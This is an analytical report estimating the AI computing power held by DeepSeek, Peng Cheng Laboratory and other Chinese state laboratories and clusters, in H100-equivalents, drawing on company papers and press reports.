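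DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and had at least 10,000 other chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), another of its papers, makes the V3 cluster sound like a measure of the company's size. It contrasts "just 2,048" H800s with the training clusters of Alibaba, ByteDance, Google, xAI and Meta, which contain tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips.

### The estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips

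Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis report, that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. They thought about 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s, and said DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. Subtracting the H800s and H100s from the total leaves about 30,000 H20s. The table adds the A100s from DeepSeek's own paper.

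| Chip | Number | H100e | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | DeepSeek's paper |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | SemiAnalysis's estimate; DeepSeek has disclosed 2,048 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | The remainder of the 50,000 |
| **Total** | **60,000** | **27,700** | |

The 50,000 Hopper chips come to 24,500 H100e in computing power, but in memory speed they would equal about 56,000 H100s. DeepSeek's stock would therefore be much better for serving users than for training.

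The number of H20s is uncertain because some may have been on order but not delivered. This hardly affects the total, since DeepSeek would still have 23,200 H100e without any H20s. The H100s matter more, because without them the total falls to 17,700 H100e. DeepSeek is unlikely to have imported 10,000 H100s legally under the American controls. It may have bought smuggled chips or used machines abroad, and "access" could cover either.

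Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. Patel and colleagues also put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion, which heise's *DeepSeek* relates to a total of 60,000 chips. That is about $27,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. But SemiAnalysis probably calculated the cost from the number of chips, so the cost doesn't confirm that number. DeepSeek claimed in job advertisements to have access to tens of thousands of chips. This is only slightly better evidence, because a company with 10,000 A100s and a few thousand H800s could have claimed almost the same.

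Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, gave CNBC a higher figure of 50,000 H100s. heise suggests that Wang may have confused the H100 with the Hopper generation as a whole. That seems likely, since his number matches SemiAnalysis's total for all three Hopper models.

If SemiAnalysis was roughly right, the V3 training cluster was about 8% of DeepSeek's Hopper computing power. The 20,000 H100s and H800s could have supplied all of V3's chip-hours in six days, assuming they worked together without losing speed. The small training cost is therefore very weak evidence of the size of the stock. DeepSeek could have spent most of the year's computing power on experiments and serving users.

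Even so, DeepSeek's estimated 27,700 H100e is only 8% to 27% of what ByteDance probably owns, though the ByteDance estimate is more recent. DeepSeek may have bought many chips since January 2025. H200s could have greatly increased its stock, since the reported American limit of 75,000 per customer is almost three times DeepSeek's estimated total, but there is no public data on whether any arrived.

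DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has long described chips as the company's main constraint. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes his 2024 remark that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". When DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, it told customers that a shortage of high-end computing power limited how much work V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, could handle for users, according to Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026). DeepSeek was counting on Huawei to relieve the shortage, and expected to cut the price sharply once systems built from Huawei's Ascend 950 chips went on sale in volume later that year.

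### Serving users on Huawei chips

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so any company can run them on its own machines. Reports that "DeepSeek runs on Ascend" may therefore refer to chips owned by someone other than DeepSeek.

The first large installation was of this kind. In late January 2025, Huawei and DeepSeek set up more than 3,000 Ascend chips to run V3 and R1 in Huawei's cloud data centre in Gui'an, in south-western China. Eastmoney takes this account from a book on Ascend by Fang Xingdong, a professor at Zhejiang University. The chips shouldn't count as DeepSeek's holdings, because they were in Huawei's cloud. That September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that DeepSeek still processed most of its tokens on Western hardware.

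V4 brought DeepSeek and Huawei closer together. Huawei said it had fully adapted its large Ascend systems to run V4 and, according to the South China Morning Post, credited close work with DeepSeek before the release. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba then contacted Huawei about new orders for Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). DeepSeek's software choices can thus increase demand for Ascends well beyond the number it uses itself.

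On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for the public. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that DeepInfer already handles large-scale user traffic for the V4.1-Flash model on Ascend 950s. This is much better evidence that Ascends are useful than a demonstration would be, because slow or unreliable service would drive customers away. But DeepSeek did not say how many Ascends it uses or what share of its traffic runs on them.

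DeepSeek also published the income from one type of Ascend 950 machine. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, each chip earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour handling requests that average 98,000 tokens of input. That figure is presumably for a busy chip, but it is almost nine times the $2 hourly rent DeepSeek once assumed for an H800. Even if an Ascend 950 costs several times that much to run, DeepSeek would have good reason to want more of them.

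DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's SM100 chips, which belong to the restricted Blackwell generation. DeepSeek may have access to some, perhaps in rented data centres abroad, or it may have written the code for users in other countries, so software support alone is not evidence that it owns any.

### Training on Huawei chips

Training is harder to move to a new chip than serving. If a group of chips serving users fails, other groups can take over, but one slow or faulty chip can hold up an entire training run.

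DeepSeek apparently ran into this problem in 2025. Patel and colleagues reported in September that its use of Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. They didn't describe what went wrong, but Huawei's software is one likely cause. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, as prone to crashes and poorly documented. DeepSeek also measured Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100. Social media rumours claimed that DeepSeek had trained a model called R2 on the older Ascend 910B, but Blablová and Rahman found no confirmation and noted that DeepSeek had so far trained its language models on Nvidia chips.

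It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Huawei's announcement in April 2026 covered only inference. The South China Morning Post reported that leading Chinese models still relied on advanced American chips for training, but didn't name the chips used for V4. Nvidia chips seem most likely, since DeepSeek had run into difficulties earlier and a successful switch to Ascend would have been a major selling point for Huawei.

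Two months later, news outlets ran headlines saying that Huawei chips had trained a DeepSeek model. In the project, called *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team took DeepSeek's finished V4-Pro, whose weights are public, and adjusted all the weights in further training. The team came from Huawei and several Shenzhen institutions, including the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, and not from DeepSeek. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, equal to about 770 H100e.

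This was post-training, which refines a model that has already learned from general text. It can take far less computing than pretraining. For V3, DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours on post-training and 2.664 million on pretraining. Newer models may need much more post-training, and adjusting 1.6 trillion weights across 1,000 chips is an engineering achievement. But the project didn't test whether a far larger cluster of Ascends can keep working together for the length of a pretraining run. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but still struggle with training.

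DeepSeek now plans to try pretraining on Chinese chips. Liang told investors that using more of them for training was a major priority, and he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of the basic software it had published for Nvidia chips. One of these, DeepEP, moves data between the chips in a cluster, so the work is useful for training as well as serving. DeepSeek is also helping Huawei design future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*.

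In early November several outlets reported that DeepSeek would pretrain its next model, V5, on Ascends. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the main training chip. The reports may all come from one source. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites STAR Market Daily, a newspaper in the same group as the Cailian news agency. Eastmoney carried Cailian's story the same day. Cailian relied on unnamed people in the chip supply chain, who may have an interest in promoting Chinese hardware. The plan fits what Liang reportedly told investors, but DeepSeek had similar hopes for Ascend in 2025 and had to accept a delay.

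### A data centre in Inner Mongolia

SemiAnalysis wrote in early 2025 that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres. Since July 2026 Bloomberg has reported on a planned DeepSeek site of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, some 350 kilometres from Beijing. It would be much larger than anything the company is known to have used. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* says part of the site should start operating by the end of 2027, while The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says it could be early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the project.

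DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Huawei rates the 950DT at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or half an H100e, so the chips would add about 81,000 H100e. That is nearly three times the early 2025 estimate of DeepSeek's entire stock. The chips would fill only part of the site, because they would use less than half a gigawatt even if each needed 2.8 kilowatts, twice the allowance for an H100.

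The timing depends on how fast Huawei can make the chips. DeepSeek plans to use them for inference and, as of September, had no plans to train on them. The reports about V5 may still be consistent with this, since DeepSeek could train on a separate delivery of Ascends or could have changed its mind by November. DeepSeek is also reportedly developing its own inference chip with the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which The Next Web suggests could eventually replace some of its Huawei hardware.

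A count of DeepSeek's holdings for December 2026 should exclude all 160,000 chips. The Ascend 950s already serving its users are part of the computing power it uses, but DeepSeek has not disclosed how many there are or who owns them.

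## Peng Cheng Laboratory and other state laboratories

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen is the clearest case of a Chinese state laboratory with large AI computers of its own. In October 2026 it was running Chinese chips equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s in Cloud Brain III, a machine that was still under construction and more than a year and a half late. Even when complete, Cloud Brain III will have about half the rated computing power of the H20s that ByteDance bought in 2024.

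The governments of Guangdong province and Shenzhen founded Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a policy brief from the Berlin research institute MERICS. The laboratory builds some AI models and also lets companies and universities use its machines. MERICS describes this second role as a public service. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, promised in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System* (2020) to provide enough computing power to pretrain large models, and said the models must be open source.

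### The Cloud Brain machines

| Machine | Date | Chips | Rated speed (petaflops) | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud Brain I | 2019 | Nvidia | 120 | 60 to 120 |
| Cloud Brain II | 2020 | About 4,000 Ascend 910As | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Cloud Brain III, part in trial operation | October 2026 | Chinese | 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Cloud Brain III, full plan | Unfinished | Ascend 910C, as announced in 2023 | 16,000 | About 16,000 |

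The H100e figures are calculated on the assumption that all the speeds are for 16-bit numbers. A petaflops, often written "P" in Chinese reports, is a thousandth of an exaflops.

Peng Cheng Laboratory's first machine, Cloud Brain I, used American chips from Nvidia. China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer* gives Gao's figures for the first two machines but doesn't name the Nvidia model. If it was the V100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip at the time, Cloud Brain I had just under 1,000 of them. The V100 has no fast 8-bit mode, so the H100e estimate could be as low as 60.

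Peng Cheng Laboratory built Cloud Brain II with Huawei. Shine's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI* describes a first phase of 100 petaflops and a plan to reach 1,000 the following year. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) reported that the partners installed the machine in September 2020 on about 3,000 square metres of a Shenzhen industrial park. Trial operation had begun by November, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

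Cloud Brain II's 1,000-petaflop figure is fairly certain to be for 16-bit precision. The machine uses Huawei's Atlas 900 system, and Huawei's *Atlas 900 Computing Cluster (model 9000)* lists the system at 256 to 1,024 petaflops at that precision, so Cloud Brain II is close to the largest version. Each Ascend 910 chip performs about 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 1,000 petaflops takes about 3,900 chips.

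TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chips until September 2020, when American rules stopped it from supplying the company. The laboratory's Cloud Brain II was nearly finished by then, but any larger successor would depend on chips that Huawei found much harder to make.

Huawei used the laboratory's machines to develop its PanGu language models. *PanGu-α* (2021) describes the first of these, including a version with 200 billion weights trained on 2,048 Ascend 910s, about half of Cloud Brain II. It was one of the largest language models in the world at the time, and its developers trained it without Nvidia chips. The laboratory later released its own open-source model, PengCheng Mind, which MERICS says is based on Huawei's MindSpore software.

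Cloud Brain II now looks small. It has half the rated speed of the cluster of 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. If it had run as close to its rated speed as DeepSeek's cluster did, pretraining V3 would have occupied the whole machine for nearly four months, compared with less than two at DeepSeek. It would probably have taken even longer, because Cloud Brain II's older chips have less memory.

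The laboratory is also unlikely to give one project the whole machine for that long. Gu (2025) reports in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* that Cloud Brain II helps support tens of thousands of researchers across the country. If 20,000 of them used it at once, every five people would share one chip.

### Cloud Brain III

Gao announced Cloud Brain III in November 2023. Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023) reports that the system would use the new Ascend 910C, reach up to 16,000 petaflops and "probably be the world's largest" AI computing platform. China Economic Review adds that the laboratory expected to introduce it between late 2024 and early 2025.

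It missed that date by a wide margin. On 30 June 2026 the news agency Cailian still gave 16,000 petaflops as the machine's planned full size. In mid-October, at a conference in Shenzhen, 10,000 petaflops of Chinese computing power entered trial operation, according to 睿思网's *鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026), an item from an infrastructure news account. The item says the machine will now operate while construction continues. Cloud Brain III was therefore about five eighths complete by rated speed, with no published date for the rest.

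The item is short and doesn't name the chip or the number format. The 10,000 figure is plausible because it fits Cailian's account, four months earlier, of an unfinished machine, but a technical report from the laboratory would be much better evidence.

The planned 16,000 petaflops probably refers to 16-bit operations, because Gao gave the speeds of all three machines in the same talk and his figure for Cloud Brain II was 16-bit. An Ascend 910C performs about 760 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit rate, so the planned machine would need about 21,000 chips. At 0.99 petaflops per H100, it would equal about 16,000 H100e.

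Figures for Huawei's systems give nearly the same number of chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 is a supernode, a group of chips with links fast enough for software to treat them almost as one computer. *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode*, by China Research Collective, describes 384 Ascend 910C chips in 48 servers of eight. Huawei (2025) rates a system of this size at 300 petaflops, or 0.78 per chip. At that rating, Cloud Brain III would need about 20,500 chips, or 53 supernodes. If the official figure is an 8-bit speed, the plan would need only about 10,500 chips, equivalent to about 8,000 H100e.

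If the stated speed is for 16-bit calculations, the part now running would contain about 13,000 Ascend 910Cs. The laboratory may have switched to a newer chip during the delay, since the October item mentions only a Chinese supernode design. That would change the number of chips but hardly affect the total in H100e, which depends on the machine's combined speed.

Some of the machine's publicity is about its storage, from which we can learn little about its AI chips. In June 2026 Cloud Brain III took first place in IO500, a ranking of how fast supercomputers read and write data. Science and Technology Daily's *603334分，斩获双料第一* (2026) reports a combined storage speed of more than 100 terabytes per second. Fast storage is useful in training because developers regularly save a copy of the model and its training state, so that they don't lose weeks of work if a chip fails. A copy for a model with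 a trillion weights takes up about 14 terabytes, which Cloud Brain III could in principle write in a fraction of a second.

The result shows that much of the storage was working by June, four months before the chips entered trial operation. The same articles mention 512 nodes in a passage about the storage system, so these shouldn't be counted as AI servers. With eight Ascend 910Cs each, 512 AI servers would provide only about 3,100 petaflops, a fifth of the plan.

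Gao's claim about the world's largest platform is also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the DayOne campus in Johor has 36 times the computing power planned for Cloud Brain III. Cailian now claims only that the finished machine will be the largest of its kind among China's major state science facilities. Shenzhen also has an 11,000-petaflop cluster of Ascend 910Cs, slightly larger than the part of Cloud Brain III in operation. The two appear to be separate projects, but they are similar enough in size and location that someone compiling a national count could easily confuse them.

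### Compared with one year of ByteDance's purchases

The 230,000 H20s ByteDance added in 2024 equal about 34,000 H100e, twice the planned size of Cloud Brain III and more than three times the part in operation. The gap is far wider for running models for users, which depends more on memory bandwidth. An Ascend 910C has a bandwidth of about 3.2 terabytes per second and an H20 about 4, so ByteDance's 2024 H20s have about 14 times the total memory bandwidth planned for Cloud Brain III.

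ByteDance was also buying chips from Huawei. By July 2024 it had received Ascend 910Bs totaling up to 10,000 H100e, about as much computing power as the laboratory had running more than two years later.

The laboratory compares better on training. Each Ascend 910C has about five times the rated arithmetic speed of an H20, and Cloud Brain III puts its chips in one machine, whereas ByteDance's H20s may be spread across many buildings and spend most of their time answering requests. DeepSeek measured the 910C at 60% of an H100's performance. At that rate, the 13,000 chips now running could supply the chip-hours used to train V3 in about 15 days, if they worked together as smoothly as DeepSeek's did.

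That condition is hard to meet. A training run on all the chips Cloud Brain III has in operation would use about 13 times as many as James reports for the post-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with proportionally more chances for a chip to fail.

ByteDance rents an estimated 20 to 50 times as much computing power abroad as the full Cloud Brain III will provide. Even DeepSeek's estimated 28,000 H100e in early 2025 exceeded the finished machine's capacity. But the November 2026 rule on remote access can't reduce the laboratory's access to Cloud Brain III.

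### China Computing Net

Peng Cheng Laboratory also leads China Computing Net, or C2NET, a project with Huawei to connect AI computing centres, groups of data centres and supercomputers. Gu reports that C2NET has connected centres in more than 20 cities. The project is part of a larger national programme that China's state planning agency launched in 2021, partly because American export controls had made it more important to use scarce chips efficiently. MERICS quotes Gao's comparison with electricity, in which customers would pay for computing power and use it without caring where it came from.

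In July 2026 Gao gave a sober account of how far the work had got. He divided it into three stages, according to a machine-translated news item on the trading platform Webull:

| Stage | What it involves | Gao's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register | Listing the country's computing resources in one database | 70% complete |
| Closed groups | Joint computing for selected users, such as groups of companies | About five years |
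| Public service | Open access, with billing and management in place | Perhaps ten or twenty years |

So in 2026 the national network is mainly a register. The laboratory supplies the National Data Administration with the database, which shows each centre's operating state in real time. The government may therefore have much of the information about Chinese AI chips that outside analysts lack. If Gao's 70% refers to AI computing alone, the database covers about 1.5 million H100e of the official total for June 2026, around 150 times what the laboratory had running in October. But he may have been counting centres or including ordinary computing.

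The laboratory can see those machines in a database, but it doesn't own them and can't combine them into one giant cluster, because chips exchange too much data during training. In the usual method, each group of chips processes a different batch of text and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups must then combine their results before starting the next batch, or they would soon be training different models.

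For most of V3's pretraining, DeepSeek processed about 63 million tokens between updates, which took its cluster about 20 seconds. If the work were split between clusters in two cities, each update would also require sending the proposed changes to the model's 671 billion weights. At two bytes each, these come to 1.3 terabytes, which would take about 107 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. The chips would be idle for at least four fifths of the time.

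The same exchange is much faster within a single site. According to China Research Collective, the links from one CloudMatrix 384 to its neighbours have a total capacity of 76.8 terabits per second, 768 times that of the assumed connection between cities. At full speed, they would transfer the 1.3 terabytes in about 0.14 seconds.

Engineers can reduce the traffic by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often, though this usually risks making the model worse. Peng Cheng Laboratory and Baidu published a technique for this in 2022, called Nebula-I, which MERICS mentions. It trains models jointly in the cloud and is designed for clusters with slow connections between them. Faster connections would also help. Fang Lei of the computing provider Jiuzhang told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that a company building a large model could buy computing power from several providers and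 use it together over high-speed private networks. He has a commercial interest in the idea because Jiuzhang is one of the providers.

C2NET's mix of chips causes further trouble. In a shared training run, the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones unless the developer divides the work very precisely. Each kind of chip also needs its own software. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) lists mixed chips in different regions, network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply with demand among the problems that increasingly hold the industry back. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal that building a computing network is far more complicated than piling up chips.

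A network is much more useful for jobs that fit inside one centre. A university group that needs 64 chips for a week can use any centre with 64 free, and a hospital can run a finished model at a centre in a nearby city. Twenty centres with 1,000 chips each could serve thousands of such users well but could not train a model that needs 10,000 chips in one place. A count of holdings should credit each centre's chips to the centre's owner and credit the laboratory only with the Cloud Brains.

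The laboratory may also have influence beyond its own hardware. In July 2026 it published a white paper with a standard definition of a supernode, after working with more than 30 companies, universities and institutes. China Science Daily names Huawei, Baidu, China Telecom and China Mobile among them. Common standards could make it easier to connect machines from different builders, though they would not add any chips.

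### Laboratories in Shanghai, Beijing and Hangzhou

The evidence on other state laboratories comes mostly from papers on their models. A paper may name the chips used, but the researchers could have borrowed or rented them, and a laboratory can own many chips that never appear in a paper. None of the figures below is an estimate of total holdings.

Shanghai AI Laboratory develops the InternLM family of language models. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes tests of the laboratory's training software on up to 1,024 chips. That is about 320 H100e if the chips were A100s or A800s, or about 1,000 if they were H800s. In 2025 the laboratory released XTuner V1, training software that, according to its documentation, runs more efficiently on Huawei's Ascend supernodes than on Nvidia's H800. The developers must have had access to both, or to results from a partner who did, to make that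 comparison.

The laboratory has close ties with companies that own a great deal of hardware. According to MERICS, the government chose Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and three other firms in 2023 to develop national standards for large language models under the laboratory's leadership. These ties could make it easier for the laboratory to borrow machines, but working together on standards is not evidence that any of the companies lent it chips.

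The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used Nvidia chips while they were legal to buy. *FLM-101B* (2023), a paper from a team led by the academy, describes training a model with 101 billion weights on 24 servers with eight A800s each. The 192 chips equal about 60 H100e. The team chose a small cluster to show that a model of that size could cost only $100,000 to train.

A year later the academy worked with the AI institute of the state operator China Telecom on a model, Tele-FLM. The model's technical report describes 112 servers with a total of 896 A800s, or about 280 H100e. That was almost five times as much hardware as a year earlier, and it may have come from either partner. The United States added the academy to its Entity List in March 2025, but the listing doesn't affect chips the academy already had.

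Zhejiang Lab, a state laboratory in Hangzhou, depended on companies' chips. In a 2024 tender, it said it could not get enough computing power from Alibaba to develop GeoGPT, its language model for earth science. It therefore planned to spend 184,000 yuan (about $26,000) on Amazon's cloud, according to Reuters. At Amazon's list price at the time, about $33 an hour for a server with eight A100s, that would have paid for one server for about a month.

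## State clusters run by cities, supercomputing centres and telecom operators

China's three state telecom operators report a combined total of almost 230 exaflops of AI computing power, or about 230,000 H100e if all their figures are for 16-bit numbers. That is 23 times what Peng Cheng Laboratory had running in October 2026, although the operators' total includes chips that China Mobile rents from others. Cities and supercomputing centres have their own clusters, most of them much smaller.

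Many state-backed sites had few customers in 2024 and 2025. The largest sites now report that more than 90% of their capacity is in use, but their figures don't cover the small, remote centres that caused much of the concern about low use.

| Type of site | Who pays for it and owns it | Main users | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City computing centre | Local governments, often through state investment companies | Local businesses, universities and research institutes | Largely Huawei Ascend |
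| Supercomputing centre | Central and local government, with state research bodies | Scientists and engineers | Hygon chips and special Chinese processors |
| Telecom operator's data centre | The operator, from its own budget | Businesses, government bodies and the operator itself | Many kinds, Chinese and foreign |

Direct public spending is small for the number of projects. Reuters (2025) reviewed government procurement documents and found 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) of state investment in computing centres in 2024, ten times as much as in 2023. The 2024 total would pay for about 50,000 H100e at Epoch AI's estimated cost for the Inner Mongolia campus. ByteDance alone reportedly spent six times as much on AI infrastructure in 2025.

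Procurement documents omit some of the state's support. Local governments have also offered builders subsidies, cheaper rent and tax relief, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough* in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian policy institute.

### Shenzhen's Huawei cluster

On 26 March 2026, Shenzhen switched on the second phase of a city cluster built with Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The new phase added 11,000 petaflops to the earlier 3,000, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* (2026). The whole cluster therefore equals about 14,100 H100e, slightly less than Peng Cheng Laboratory plans for Cloud Brain III.

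DIGITIMES Asia reports that the cluster has roughly 14,000 chips. At 0.76 petaflops each, these would provide about 10,600 petaflops, close to the capacity of the second phase alone. Both phases together would need about 18,000 chips. The count may leave out the first phase, or someone may have mistaken the number of petaflops for the number of chips.

Customers had taken all of the first phase's capacity, and nearly 50 companies, universities and research institutes signed up for the second phase. An even split of its estimated 14,500 chips would give each about 290. That is enough to adapt an existing model or run one for a company's customers, but DeepSeek used seven times as many to train V3.

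According to the project's materials, the cluster reached a "linearity" of 93% when training Pangu-718B, a language model with 718 billion weights, meaning that its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips. Global Times reports that an average of 0.3 in every thousand devices in the first phase failed each day. If that rate applies to individual chips and holds for the second phase, about four chips would fail each day, or about 250 during a training run as long as V3's.

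Such failures are manageable because training can resume from saved copies of the model. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or nearly eight a day. The Shenzhen figures are not directly comparable, since a failed device is not the same as an interrupted run, and they come from people promoting the cluster.

Much smaller places have computing centres too. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) describes one in Lichuan, a county-level city in Hubei province, that uses Ascend chips to run a model for planning tourists' trips. Such a service needs few chips, so most of a centre could sit idle even if many visitors used it.

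The industry ministry counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips at the end of 2025. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) gives 52 for the end of September 2026. Both counts are national, and neither is split by owner. Some of the clusters almost certainly belong to private firms, since ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024.

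The number of clusters that meet the threshold is also a poor measure of computing power. A cluster of 10,000 H20s provides 1,500 H100e and one of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs provides 7,700, but each counts as one cluster.

Global Times, citing a Shenzhen newspaper, calls the city's new cluster China's first with 10,000 Ascend 910C chips. If that is correct, all 42 clusters in the earlier count used older Ascends, other Chinese chips, Nvidia chips or a mixture. The claim seems to conflict with Epoch AI's speculative estimate that the Inner Mongolia campus linked to ByteDance holds about 160,000 910Cs, but a private company could have built a larger cluster without announcing it.

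### Sugon's 100,000 chips in Zhengzhou

Sugon, a supercomputer maker affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has built a much larger cluster in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. The cluster is the core site of the national supercomputing network, which lets researchers and companies use machines at centres around the country.

| Date in 2026 | AI chips in Zhengzhou | H100e at 0.17 per chip |
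| --- | --- | --- |
| Early February | 30,000, in trial operation | 5,100 |
| Mid-April | 60,000 | 10,200 |
| July | 100,000, under the name Sugon 8000 | 17,000 |

The February and April figures come from *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months*, a South China Morning Post story carried by The Star. The 100,000 chips appear to include the earlier 60,000. Chen (2026), in *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了*, calls the new system the network's 100,000-chip core site. The whole network also grew from more than 200,000 AI chips in April to 250,000 in July, about the increase that expanding the Zhengzhou site from 60,000 to 100,000 would produce. Adding the two clusters together would therefore count most of the first cluster's chips twice.

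Chen names Hygon, a Chinese chip designer in which Sugon holds a large stake, among the suppliers. The United States put both companies on its Entity List in June 2019, so they were unlikely to be able to use Nvidia chips on this scale. Ma (2026) writes in *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* that the April cluster uses six types of chip that Sugon developed itself. These probably include chips for networking and control as well as for calculation.

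Neither article names the AI chip model. Hygon's earlier AI chips each count as about 0.17 H100e, slightly more than an H20. If the new chips are twice as fast, Sugon 8000 provides 34,000 H100e, the same as ByteDance's H20 purchases in 2024.

Sugon 8000 is in operation. Sugon announced its completion on 10 July 2026 and connected it to the national network at the same time. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) describes a display of the hardware at a conference on high-performance computing in October. By then, more than 20 programs were running on the full system.

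People's Daily's *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来* (2026) reports that the 100,000-chip cluster reached full load in its first week and handled more than 150,000 jobs a day on average. At full load it supplies 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so the average job used at most 16. By comparison, DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3. A few large jobs may have taken most of the cluster's time, but most users evidently needed little computing power.

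Many of those users are scientists. The Star mentions a state laboratory that simulates how proteins fold and an institute that screens new materials. Sugon designed the system for the precise 64-bit calculations used in this sort of work, as well as the 16-bit and 8-bit calculations common in AI. H100e doesn't count 64-bit speed, so it understates how useful the machine is to scientists.

The national network began operating in April 2024 and has more than 1.4 million users, according to People's Daily. New users get 200 free chip-hours, enough to run one chip for about eight days. Like Peng Cheng Laboratory's China Computing Net, the network provides access to machines in separate centres, so its 250,000 chips are not additional to the chips in those centres.

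Sugon and the AI for Science Institute in Beijing have started developing and building a second cluster with 100,000 Chinese chips, though Chen gives no completion date.

### LineShine, a supercomputer without AI chips

Shenzhen also has LineShine, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The city's national supercomputing centre, which has been on the Entity List since 2021, designed it with a Shenzhen cloud company and other partners. LineShine has 22,680 servers, each with two Chinese general-purpose processors, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). The processors contain special circuits for the matrix multiplications used in AI, so the machine has no separate AI chips.

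LineShine's value depends heavily on the number format:

| Number format | Rated speed (exaflops) | Number of H100s with the same rated speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit | 2.7 | About 40,000 |
| 16-bit | 11 | About 11,000 |
| 8-bit (whole numbers) | 40.2 | About 20,000 |

Scientists often need 64-bit numbers because rounding errors can build up over the millions of steps in a simulation of the weather or of air flowing past a wing. AI training tolerates much less precise numbers, and Nvidia designed the H100 accordingly. The chip is about 15 times as fast in 16-bit as in 64-bit, while LineShine is only four times as fast in 16-bit as in 64-bit.

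The 8-bit figure is less relevant to training because it applies to whole numbers, which are useful for inference. Training in 8-bit generally uses a floating-point format that Dongarra doesn't list. The 16-bit comparison with 11,000 H100s is therefore a better guide for training a language model.

LineShine also uses almost three times as much power as H100s with the same total rated 16-bit speed. It draws about 42 megawatts, enough to run 30,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each.

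Each processor also has only 32 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 80 on an H100. A large model would have to be split into more pieces, and the processors would need to exchange more data. LineShine's network gives each server 1.6 terabits per second, or 100 gigabytes per second for each processor, a quarter of the 400 gigabytes per second that even the H800's reduced links carry.

Software for LineShine is improving, but it has to be adapted to the machine. LineShine's developers rewrote the code for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate different parts of a text, and made it 13.6 times as fast on average as the best earlier version. The size of the gain suggests that ordinary AI software would leave much of the machine's speed unused.

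None of this rules out training AI models on LineShine, and Dongarra says the system supports it. Judging by arithmetic speed alone, LineShine could pretrain DeepSeek's V3 model in about ten days if it reached the same share of its rated 16-bit speed as DeepSeek's cluster did.

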